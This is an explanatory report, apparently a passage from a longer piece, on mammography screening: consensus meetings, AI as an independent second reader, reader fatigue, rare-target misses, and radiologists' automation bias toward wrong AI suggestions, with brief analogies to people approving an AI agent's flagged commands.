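|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | about 437,100 | 0 | – | 735 (1.7 per 1,000) |
| One positive | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 (7.9%) | 97 (3.6 per 1,000) |
| Both positive | 14,204 | 10,970 (77%) | 2,327 (21.2%) | 20 (6.2 per 1,000) |

The consensus meetings recalled only a quarter of the women on whom the readers disagreed, partly because a score of 2 expresses so little suspicion. The women recalled included 697 with cancer, who accounted for 23% of all the cancers that screening found. The English figure of 8.9% is lower mainly because it includes only cancers that the first reader missed, while the Norwegian figure includes those that either reader missed. If the first and second readers in Norway missed equal numbers, the comparable Norwegian figure would be about 11.5%.

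The Norwegian counts also allow a rough test of whether the readers' misses were independent. Both readers flagged 2,327 of the cancers that screening found, and each reader flagged an average of about 348 that the other missed. If the misses were independent, the second reader's ratio of misses to flags should be the same, about 348 to 2,327, whether or not the first reader flagged the cancer. The second reader flagged about 348 of the cancers that the first missed, and should therefore have missed about 348 × 348 / 2,327 = 52 others that the first also missed.

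Both readers had cleared 735 women who later developed interval cancers. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. At that rate, roughly 150 to 180 of the 735 cancers would have been visible, about three times the number expected if the readers had missed cancers independently. Although the readers could not see each other's scores, they apparently tended to miss the same cancers.

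### What happened to the dismissed cases

The meetings dismissed 30,242 cases, nearly 90% of them after only one reader had given a positive score. Of the women dismissed, 117 had an interval cancer, or 3.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both readers had cleared. After adjustment for age and for whether it was a woman's first screen, dismissed women were about 2.4 times as likely to have an interval cancer (odds ratio 2.4, margin of error 1.9 to 2.9).

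Among the women the meeting dismissed, 117 had an interval cancer, compared with about 51 expected if their risk had been the same as that of women whom both readers had cleared. One reader's suspicion therefore still indicated a higher risk after the meeting had overruled it. Dismissed women were also more likely to have a cancer found at their next screening, with an odds ratio of 2.8.

Still, the meetings were right to dismiss most of these cases. Of the 27,008 women dismissed after a disagreement, 340 (1.3%) had a cancer diagnosed before or at the next screening. Recalling all of them would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 9.6% and found at most one cancer for every 79 extra recalls. The yield would probably have been even lower, because some of the 340 cancers had not yet developed or were still invisible. Among the women the meetings did recall after a disagreement, one in 13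 had cancer.

The higher risk among dismissed women does not prove that the dissenting reader saw the cancer. The reader may have flagged a harmless spot in a woman whose breasts were hard to read or who was already at higher risk. Martiniussen and colleagues analysed the data by woman rather than by breast, so the later cancer could have been in the other breast.

An audit in the English East Midlands by Jenkins and colleagues suggests that dissenting readers did see some of the cancers. According to Hackney's summary, reviewers re-examining the earlier mammograms found uncertain or suspicious signs in 36.1% of the interval cancers that at least one reader had flagged, compared with 19.4% of those that neither had flagged. Similarly, in an Irish study, 1,285 women returned for their next screening after a group had discussed their mammograms, and 12 had cancer at the site that had originally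 caused concern (Radiology Business).

A wrong dismissal can be serious. The Norwegian interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) that followed a dismissal had a median size of 20 mm, and 42% had spread to lymph nodes. When the readers disagreed but the meeting recalled the woman, the cancers had a median size of 11 mm and 16% had spread. The delay accounts for only part of this difference, since interval cancers also tend to grow faster.

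Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two. A similar follow-up would make sense when a user allows an AI agent's command that a classifier has flagged. The user will often be right, but a record of these commands would let someone check later which ones caused harm.

### One arbitrator or a group

Of the 33 centres in the large English study, 11 used a third reader to settle disagreements and 22 used a group. Hackney reviewed 26 studies of arbitration and consensus and found none that compared the accuracy of the two methods on disputed cases. She found that English services seemed to be moving towards groups. Possible reasons include the chance to learn from difficult cases, a wish to share responsibility, and a belief, for which she found no evidence, that groups miss fewer cancers.

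The indirect comparisons in her review conflict. Blanks and colleagues (1998) found that centres using consensus recalled fewer women, while those using arbitration found more cancers relative to the number expected. For small invasive cancers in women who had been screened before, the ratio was 1.18 with arbitration and 1.00 with consensus. But in a set of test cases used by Groenewoud and colleagues (2007), consensus led to more recalls than arbitration (73.8% compared with 52.7%).

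Hackney, in *Are there characteristics associated with higher performing breast units*, later analysed figures from all 80 English screening units and found that average recall rates and detection of small cancers did not differ significantly between the arbitration methods. But only a few per cent of women have a disputed mammogram, so a unit's averages would change little even if groups judged these cases much better or worse than single arbitrators.

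Results from individual programmes do not settle the matter either.

| Programme | Who decided | Disputed cases recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry area, England | One third reader | 27% of 5,635 | 8.4% |
| Norway | The two readers, with a third if needed | 25% of 35,818 | 7.9% |
| Dublin, Ireland | Three to five radiologists | 40% of 2,565 | about 10.5% |
| Netherlands | Three radiologists, any of whom could recall | 49% of 183 | 22% |

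The Coventry figures come from Garnett (2011), *Arbitration cancers*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes the Irish meetings. The Dutch panel had the highest yield, but it saw a different selection of cases. In Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, the two readers first discussed their 332 disagreements and resolved 149, so the panel saw only the remaining 183. In Norway, one score of "probably benign" was enough to start a discussion.

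The Dutch panel also missed cancers, even though any single member could have a woman recalled. Of the 94 women it dismissed, 3 had cancer at the disputed site two years later. Recalling all 183 women would have raised the recall rate at repeat screenings only from 0.8% to 0.9%. A programme gains little by overruling the more suspicious reader when disagreements are this rare.

Group discussion can also bring back the influence that blinding is meant to remove, because readers may defer to a senior radiologist who speaks first. Hackney found no research on how hierarchy affects breast screening meetings. Combining separate votes without discussion avoids the problem. Wolf and colleagues (2015), whose study she reviewed, tried several voting rules on test mammograms and found that larger groups caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. That result supports having more independent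 opinions, but it doesn't show that discussing a case helps.

### The workload of an independent AI reader

A programme's need for arbitration depends heavily on who reads the mammograms. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) compared two periods at a hospital service in Dundee. An experienced team disagreed on 0.7% of mammograms and a less experienced one on 2.5%. Replacing the second reader with software can have a much larger effect on that need.

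*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated replacing the second human reader with AI on 275,900 past mammograms from Britain and Hungary. The AI judged each mammogram without using the first reader's decision. The share of mammograms needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the estimated workload for human readers still fell by 30.0% to 44.8% because they no longer did the second reading.

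Independence alone probably explains little of this increase. The original second readers could look up the first decision, which may have kept disagreements down. But in the studies that compared blinded and informed human readers, hiding the first decision added only about 0.3 percentage points to the disagreement rate in England and 1.1 in the Netherlands. The AI added 9 points, so most of the extra disagreements must come from the AI judging the images differently from a human reader.

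The simulation could not show whether the extra arbitration would have found more cancers. When the AI disagreed with two human readers who had agreed with each other, the records often contained no arbitration decision. In those cases, Sharma and colleagues used the second reader's decision, which was the same as the first reader's, so the AI's disagreement never changed the result.

Warren and colleagues avoided this problem by having people arbitrate the disagreements. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the AI raised the arbitration rate from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other centre, which also arbitrates agreed recalls, the rate rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's alarms, including some for real cancers. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five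 times as long as a single reading.

That assumption matters a lot. Replacing one reader with AI saves one reading per mammogram. If an arbitration takes c times as much staff time as a reading, and the share of mammograms that need arbitration rises by d, the extra work is c × d readings per mammogram. With c = 5 and d = 0.09 (a rise of nine percentage points), the extra work is 0.45 readings per mammogram, less than half of what the AI saves.

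Consensus meetings take more radiologist time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) bases its estimates for Norway on one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion with an average of 2.5 radiologists. That makes c = 12.5, so a nine-point rise would add 1.1 readings per mammogram and cancel the entire saving. The researchers deliberately rounded these times up from measured averages of 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a discussion. With the measured averages, c is about 8 and the rise would use up roughly 70% of the saving.

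A quick review by one experienced reader takes far less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study in which an AI system acted as an additional reader and sent 1,345 mammograms (12.4%) for an extra human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. The reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the AI's alarms after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used.

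## Long reading sessions and rare cancers

Screening readers in England typically judge mammograms in batches of about 35 women, and they often read several batches in a row. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 has a cancer that screening will find, so nearly three batches in four would contain none if cancers fell among them at random. Psychologists expect readers to miss cancers under these conditions because attention fades over a session and people overlook things they seldom find. If both readers tire at the same point in a batch, they will be more likely to miss the same cancers, even when neither can see the other's decision.

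### From radar operators to rules on breaks

In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why air force operators were missing German submarines on their radar (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two positions instead of one. After half an hour they detected fewer of the jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance, but urging people to pay attention made no difference.

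Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes, and regulators later wrote similar limits for other work. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who check X-ray images of cabin bags should normally stop after 20 minutes and review no images for at least 10. British guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

The clock experiments may not apply to mammograms. Mackworth's signal vanished at once, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. Donald Broadbent, another British psychologist, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible.

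Researchers also disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that tired observers had only become more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that observers had become worse at telling signals from everything else. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions supported a real loss of ability. But Klein and Feltmate point out that observers in many of these experiments made almost no false alarms. In that case, greater reluctance to report signals can lower only detections, which looks like a loss of ability.

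### Reading a batch in the opposite order

The CO-OPS trial tested whether screening programmes could keep both readers from being tired when they read the same women's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres, where 360 readers judged the mammograms in 37,688 batches. For each batch, software randomly assigned the second reader to read the mammograms in either the same order as the first reader or the opposite order.

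If readers tire towards the end of a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be tired when they reach the last women. If they read in opposite orders, every woman has at least one reader who is still in the first half of the batch. That reader should catch some of the cancers the tired one misses, so disagreements, recalls and detected cancers should all rise.

Having the two readers view the cases in opposite orders made little difference to cancer detection, disagreement or recall. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Readers disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women, respectively, and the centres recalled 4.14% and 4.17%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points,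 so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

The result was the same at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, which suggests that copying did not mask a benefit of reading in the opposite order. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, which would have diluted any effect slightly.

The most likely reason for the null result is that there was little tiredness to offset. Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer at the fortieth case as at the first, but they recalled fewer women as a batch went on, from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% at the fortieth case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this did not affect disagreements because readers differ in what they find suspicious. Two readers who are both at their most willing to recall may still pick different women.

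### Up to 200 cases without a break

Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a drop in vigilance to show. But many readers in the trial had gone straight from one batch to the next. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined these batches into longer sessions, treating a session as over once the reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. They analysed only first readers' decisions, covering 1,069,566 women, and counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it within three years of a clear screen.

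Sensitivity did not measurably change over 200 cases, which took most readers about two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. Much of the fall in recall came early, and the rate was down to 3.99% by the fortieth case. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between the starting and final rates amounts to 28,400 recalls.

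Reading orders were assigned at random, and recall fell during a session both for the reader who took the list forwards and for the one who took it backwards. If the women late in the list had simply been healthier, recall should have risen for the second reader. Recall also fell within sessions of every length, so the pattern is not merely a result of quick readers with low recall rates choosing long sessions.

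The estimate for missed cancers is less precise than the one for recalls. In the model, each five further cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, the odds would fall by about 8%, with a margin from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. The English data therefore rule out a collapse in detection, though a moderate loss remains possible.

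Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which readers set two thresholds: how much evidence they need before calling something a cancer, and how long they search before giving up. Over a session, readers demand more evidence and stop searching sooner, so they recall fewer cases and read faster. This can happen without any change in their ability to tell cancers from normal tissue.

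Breaks partly reverse the shift. Readers' recall rate started at about 5% after a break of at least eight hours, and at 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. A break may therefore make a reader more willing to recall women, including healthy ones, without making the reader better at recognising cancer.

### A small loss in Norway

Norwegian data suggest that long reading sessions have a drawback that the English study did not detect. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists of mammograms from 610,104 women. A session ended when the radiologist took a break of at least 15 minutes. The estimates in the table are adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists.

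| Position in session | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% |
| 150th | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.9% |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.3% |

Between the 10th and the 200th case, false alarms fell by 15 per 1,000 readings and flagged cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000, or about one fewer cancer flagged for every 37 false alarms avoided.

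In this study, a miss was a cancer that one radiologist cleared and the other flagged, so the programme still found every cancer in the table. The study did not include interval cancers, which matter most if both readers' standards slip together.

Part of the decline may also come from the order of the cases. Some Norwegian centres apparently told radiologists about suspicious findings so that they could read those women's images first. Radiologists flagged cancer in 7.2 per 1,000 readings at the first three positions, nearly twice the rate after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left those three positions out of the adjusted estimates, but some cases moved forward could have been read slightly later in the session, and they had no batches read in reverse order to check this.

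### Why the same shift can cost more

Raising the threshold does little harm if the women who are no longer recalled almost never have cancer. In the bell-curve model, with the centres of the two curves 2.5 standard deviations apart, a lenient reader who raises specificity from 90% to 92% lowers sensitivity from 89% to 86%. A strict reader who moves from 97% to 99% avoids just as many false alarms, but sensitivity falls from 73% to 57%. The strict reader had already stopped recalling women with barely suspicious images, so the next women to be dropped include many more with cancer.

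Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that the two countries differ in this way. They contrast detection rates of "42" per thousand women in Norway and "88" in England, apparently slips for 4.2 and 8.8. Even the corrected figures are not quite comparable, because 4.2 counts the cancers a single Norwegian radiologist flagged, while the two radiologists together found about 4.9. Norway also screens women every two years rather than England's three, which leaves less time for new cancers to grow between screens.

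The false-alarm rates do not fit the proposal well. Norwegian radiologists flagged about 5.4% of healthy women early in a session, compared with about 4.3% in England, so they do not seem to have started out stricter about what they flagged. Their flags also had milder consequences, since a score of "probably benign" only sent the case to a discussion.

English and Norwegian readers may also differ in reading speed. The median Norwegian reading time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues attributed 17% of the effect on cancer detection to this faster reading. English readers took a median of 36 seconds per case across a whole session, while Hovda and colleagues reported a median of 25 in more recent Norwegian data. Readers who spend longer on each case may have a smaller drop in cancer detection when they speed up.

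But the English and Norwegian results may agree. The best English estimate is that the odds of finding a cancer fall by about 8% over 200 cases, and the Norwegian rate of flagged cancers fell by about 10% between the 10th case and the 200th. Both programmes may miss a few more cancers per hundred late in long sessions, with only the Norwegian dataset large enough to detect it.

### Breaks and working conditions

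Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin layers, which take longer to read than an ordinary mammogram. Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, had 45 British readers judge 40 such cases, 19 of them cancers, while cameras recorded their blinking. Reading took an average of 106 minutes. Twenty-one readers had breaks, usually every 40 minutes and lasting a median of 7.6 minutes, and the other 24 worked straight through.

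Readers without a break reported more fatigue at the end. Their blinks also lasted longer (296 milliseconds compared with 286), a sign of tiredness. Yet both groups judged 87% of cases correctly. Among readers without a break, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first half of the session to 90% in the second, while it stayed at 92.3% in the group with breaks. The fall amounts to roughly one cancer per reader and could be due to chance.

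The experiment cannot show that breaks are unnecessary. The researchers did not assign breaks at random. Most readers with breaks came from three centres, and those without came from three others. Nearly half the cases were cancers, so readers also had far more reason to stay alert than in ordinary screening. The study does show that people can feel tired, and look tired on camera, well before their accuracy measurably drops.

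The more reassuring English results come from specially trained readers who read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. They audit their results against their peers' and take an annual test, and their centres review interval cancers every month. They also set their own pace and choose when to stop.

Control over pace seems to matter in other work too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport screeners in which those who could work for up to an hour and stop when they wished found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. But when bags arrived quickly, detection declined over time. If people approving an AI agent's commands also caught less as a session went on, that would not contradict the English result, because they typically have neither the training nor the audit.

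### When cancers are rare

Even a fully alert reader can miss more cancers because cancers are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target among other items. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

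Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into an American hospital's normal screening work under invented names. This raised the share of cancers among the mammograms from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each planted case went to only one of them. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a test session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

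In ordinary work the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So most of these cancers were visible to a reader who expected them.

With only 50 cancers, the margin of error around the 30% runs from roughly 19% to 44%, which is still above 12%. A harder problem is that the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the test session, readers knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful and so more likely to miss cancers, the opposite of what happened. But it could also have made them more willing to raise an alarm, since a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for tests.

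False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. Under the bell-curve assumption, a reader who finds 70% of cancers with 20% false alarms would find about 77% after lowering the threshold enough to produce 27% false alarms. The radiologists found 88%. The lower threshold therefore seems to account for less than half the gain, and longer searching may account for some of the rest. The false-alarm rates come from only 50 healthy women, so this estimate is very uncertain.

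*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined a larger body of experiments, with 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they demanded much more evidence. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable difference from novices.

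The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which seems to strengthen the expectation of finding nothing. Screening readers do not get immediate feedback on the women they clear, so these experiments may overstate the effect on them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because unremarkable results went unpublished. Few of the experiments used targets as rare as cancers in screening.

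The rarity of cancers may also help explain the changes over a session. Klein and Feltmate describe one theory, that people start a session expecting too many targets and adjust as they find few. That would fit the English readers, whose recall rate fell fastest at the start. If the theory is right, limiting sessions to 20 minutes would do little for detection beyond repeatedly returning readers to their more lenient opening threshold, which would also produce more false alarms.

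### Planting known targets

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several of the many attempts that have failed to remove the effect of rarity. Researchers have shown people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, split the display in half, and made people wait before answering. Experiments in which two people search have given conflicting results.

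Becker and colleagues had more success with planted cases, which are known targets inserted among the real cases. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the real displays. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 real ones. Every extra display contained a T, and the program pointed it out after the student had answered. Students found more of the real targets in this version, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

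Airport security software projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. When a screener detects one, the software immediately tells them that the threat was not real. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and send those who score poorly for more training. Evans and colleagues proposed inserting known cancer cases into screening work for the same purpose.

A few planted cancers may be enough to measure how often radiologists miss cancers, but too few to reduce the misses. In the hospital study, cancers still made up only about 1% of the mammograms after the researchers added some, and the radiologists missed nearly a third of the added cancers. In the student study, the extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, but the students had a fifth more displays to search. Few screening programmes could spare the reading time for a similar increase.

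The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at items sharing features with the letter they had seen most often, but did not inspect more items overall. Planting mostly large, obvious masses in screening work might therefore do little to help readers find faint calcifications.

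## Readers shown wrong AI suggestions

Researchers can plant errors in AI advice, much as they plant cancers among ordinary mammograms. They choose mammograms whose true results they know, show radiologists a wrong AI suggestion beside each one, and count how often the radiologists follow it. The tendency to follow such suggestions is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting evidence against it. It resembles anchoring on a colleague's opinion. A radiologist may recall a healthy woman because the software marked something harmless, or clear a woman with cancer because it marked nothing.

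### Wrong grades from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means a finding that is very likely to be cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

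| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

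When the suggestions were right, all three groups scored almost the same. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists graded more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the least experienced. So a manager looking at routine results, where the AI is usually right, would have little chance of noticing which radiologists could catch its mistakes.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure the harm from wrong suggestions, because nobody graded the mammograms without AI. Part of the gap comes from correct suggestions raising the higher figure. A grade one step off also counts as an error, even if it would not change the decision whether to recall the woman. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use. A real product would probably be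 wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and its errors might be easier to miss because they are rare.

### Cancers that the AI missed

A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided readings. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms again with a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged 14 of the 20 healthy women.

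The AI's misses made the readers miss more cancers. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's false alarms did not make the readers raise more false alarms, and their specificity on the 14 healthy women it had flagged rose from 21% to 39%.

Eye-tracking cameras recorded the readers' fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets the lower rate as a weaker search and the shorter fixations as a quicker, more superficial look at the marked areas. Correct suggestions did not alter the readers' fixations.

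An experienced reader who inspects a spot the AI has marked may recognise that the finding is harmless. But when the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader can discover the mistake only by searching the whole image as carefully as they would without AI, and the missing mark makes that effort seem unnecessary. A person deciding whether to approve a dangerous command is in a similar position to the reader of an image with an unmarked cancer.

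But the changes in eye movement were small. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second yet missed nearly half the cancers they had previously found, so a weaker search may not fully explain the misses. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, and making them search for longer would not help.

The readers may also have used a higher threshold for recall in the second session. Everyone read without AI first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of repeating the test. But on the bell-curve assumption, a higher threshold that raised specificity from 21% to 39% would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. Sensitivity actually fell to 39%, so the AI's misses probably did some harm beyond the change in threshold. This estimate is rough because the study had only 14 cancers and 10 readers.

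Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar shift on a larger set of mammograms, using software from the same company. Three radiologists carried out double reading and consensus on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists' balance between misses and false alarms had moved towards the AI's. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

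In ordinary screening, the original readers had cleared 98% of the same healthy women. The many cancers in the test had apparently made the radiologists too suspicious, and the AI's advice partly corrected this. The advice was still bad for the women with the 39 cancers that readers missed because of it.

An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues avoids the problem of fixed order by giving the same mammograms to two separate groups, one with computer-aided detection (earlier software that marks suspicious areas) and one without. Where the software had missed the cancer, readers without it reported cancer in 46% of cases and readers with it in 21%. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes this result, which supports the conclusion that missing marks caused much of the loss Taib and colleagues measured.

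### False alarms that readers followed

Readers sometimes accept false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues tested radiologists on 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three of the sessions, a simulated AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", and an experimenter read the label aloud. The labels were deliberately wrong for 4 patients with cancer and 8 healthy patients.

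| Session | Misses on the 4 cancers labelled "normal" | False alarms on the 8 healthy patients labelled "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The misses agree with the mammography results, but the false alarms moved in the opposite direction. These estimates come from only five radiologists, so each figure for misses is based on 20 readings.

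How the software presents an alarm may explain part of the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram from the study by Taib and colleagues. The AI had marked three areas on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers marked something on it for recall when they read without AI, but only two did with AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues treated scores below 40 as negative, so readers could reasonably have found these marks reassuring. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw only the word "abnormal", without a score that could have indicated a weak finding.

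The effect of a wrong suggestion also depends on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Inspecting a marked area helps only readers who can recognise what is harmless, which most of the readers in the mammography study had spent years learning to do.

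### Better results on average

AI support can also make radiologists more accurate. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, with and without AI. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. With AI, this probability rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either change could be due to chance.

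With AI support, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, but they spent 5.4 seconds on the area containing the cancer instead of 4.4. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and high scores prompted a more careful look. Searching less where the AI flags nothing saves effort, but it also leads radiologists to miss cancers that the AI missed.

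Whether AI advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in a share e of cases, raises accuracy by g where it is right, and lowers accuracy by h where it is wrong. The average change is

(1 − e)·g − e·h

and the advice helps on average whenever e is smaller than g/(g + h).

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) provides rough values for all three quantities. Ninety-two radiologists graded both breasts on 15 mammograms, with a simulated AI that was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. They had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. When they looked, they gave the correct grade 78% of the time if the suggestion was right and 28% if it was wrong. When they didn't look, they were correct 61% of the time. If 61% is a fair baseline, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong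 ones lowered it by 33. Averaged over all 30 breasts, the gain is about 4 points, which matches the 65% accuracy of radiologists who looked at the suggestions. The baseline is imperfect because the radiologists chose when to look.

The same arithmetic can reconcile the two eye-tracking studies. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, and using it lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 points on those but raises it by 10 points on the rest, overall sensitivity rises by nearly 6 points, about as much as Gommers and colleagues measured. But readers with AI catch only 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with the 71% they would have caught without it. A radiologist can therefore find more cancers overall with AI support while becoming worse at catching the AI's misses.

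Individual readers also differ widely. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes three radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn by detection software. All three did better with the boxes when the software correctly marked the finding. When it missed the finding, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 66.7% without boxes to 16.7% with them, while the other two did slightly better. The radiologist whose accuracy fell accepted 99% of the correct boxes, while the others accepted 83% and 85%.

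Some radiologists rely on AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The AI gave a probability of disease instead of a verdict, which may have made its predictions easier to discount.

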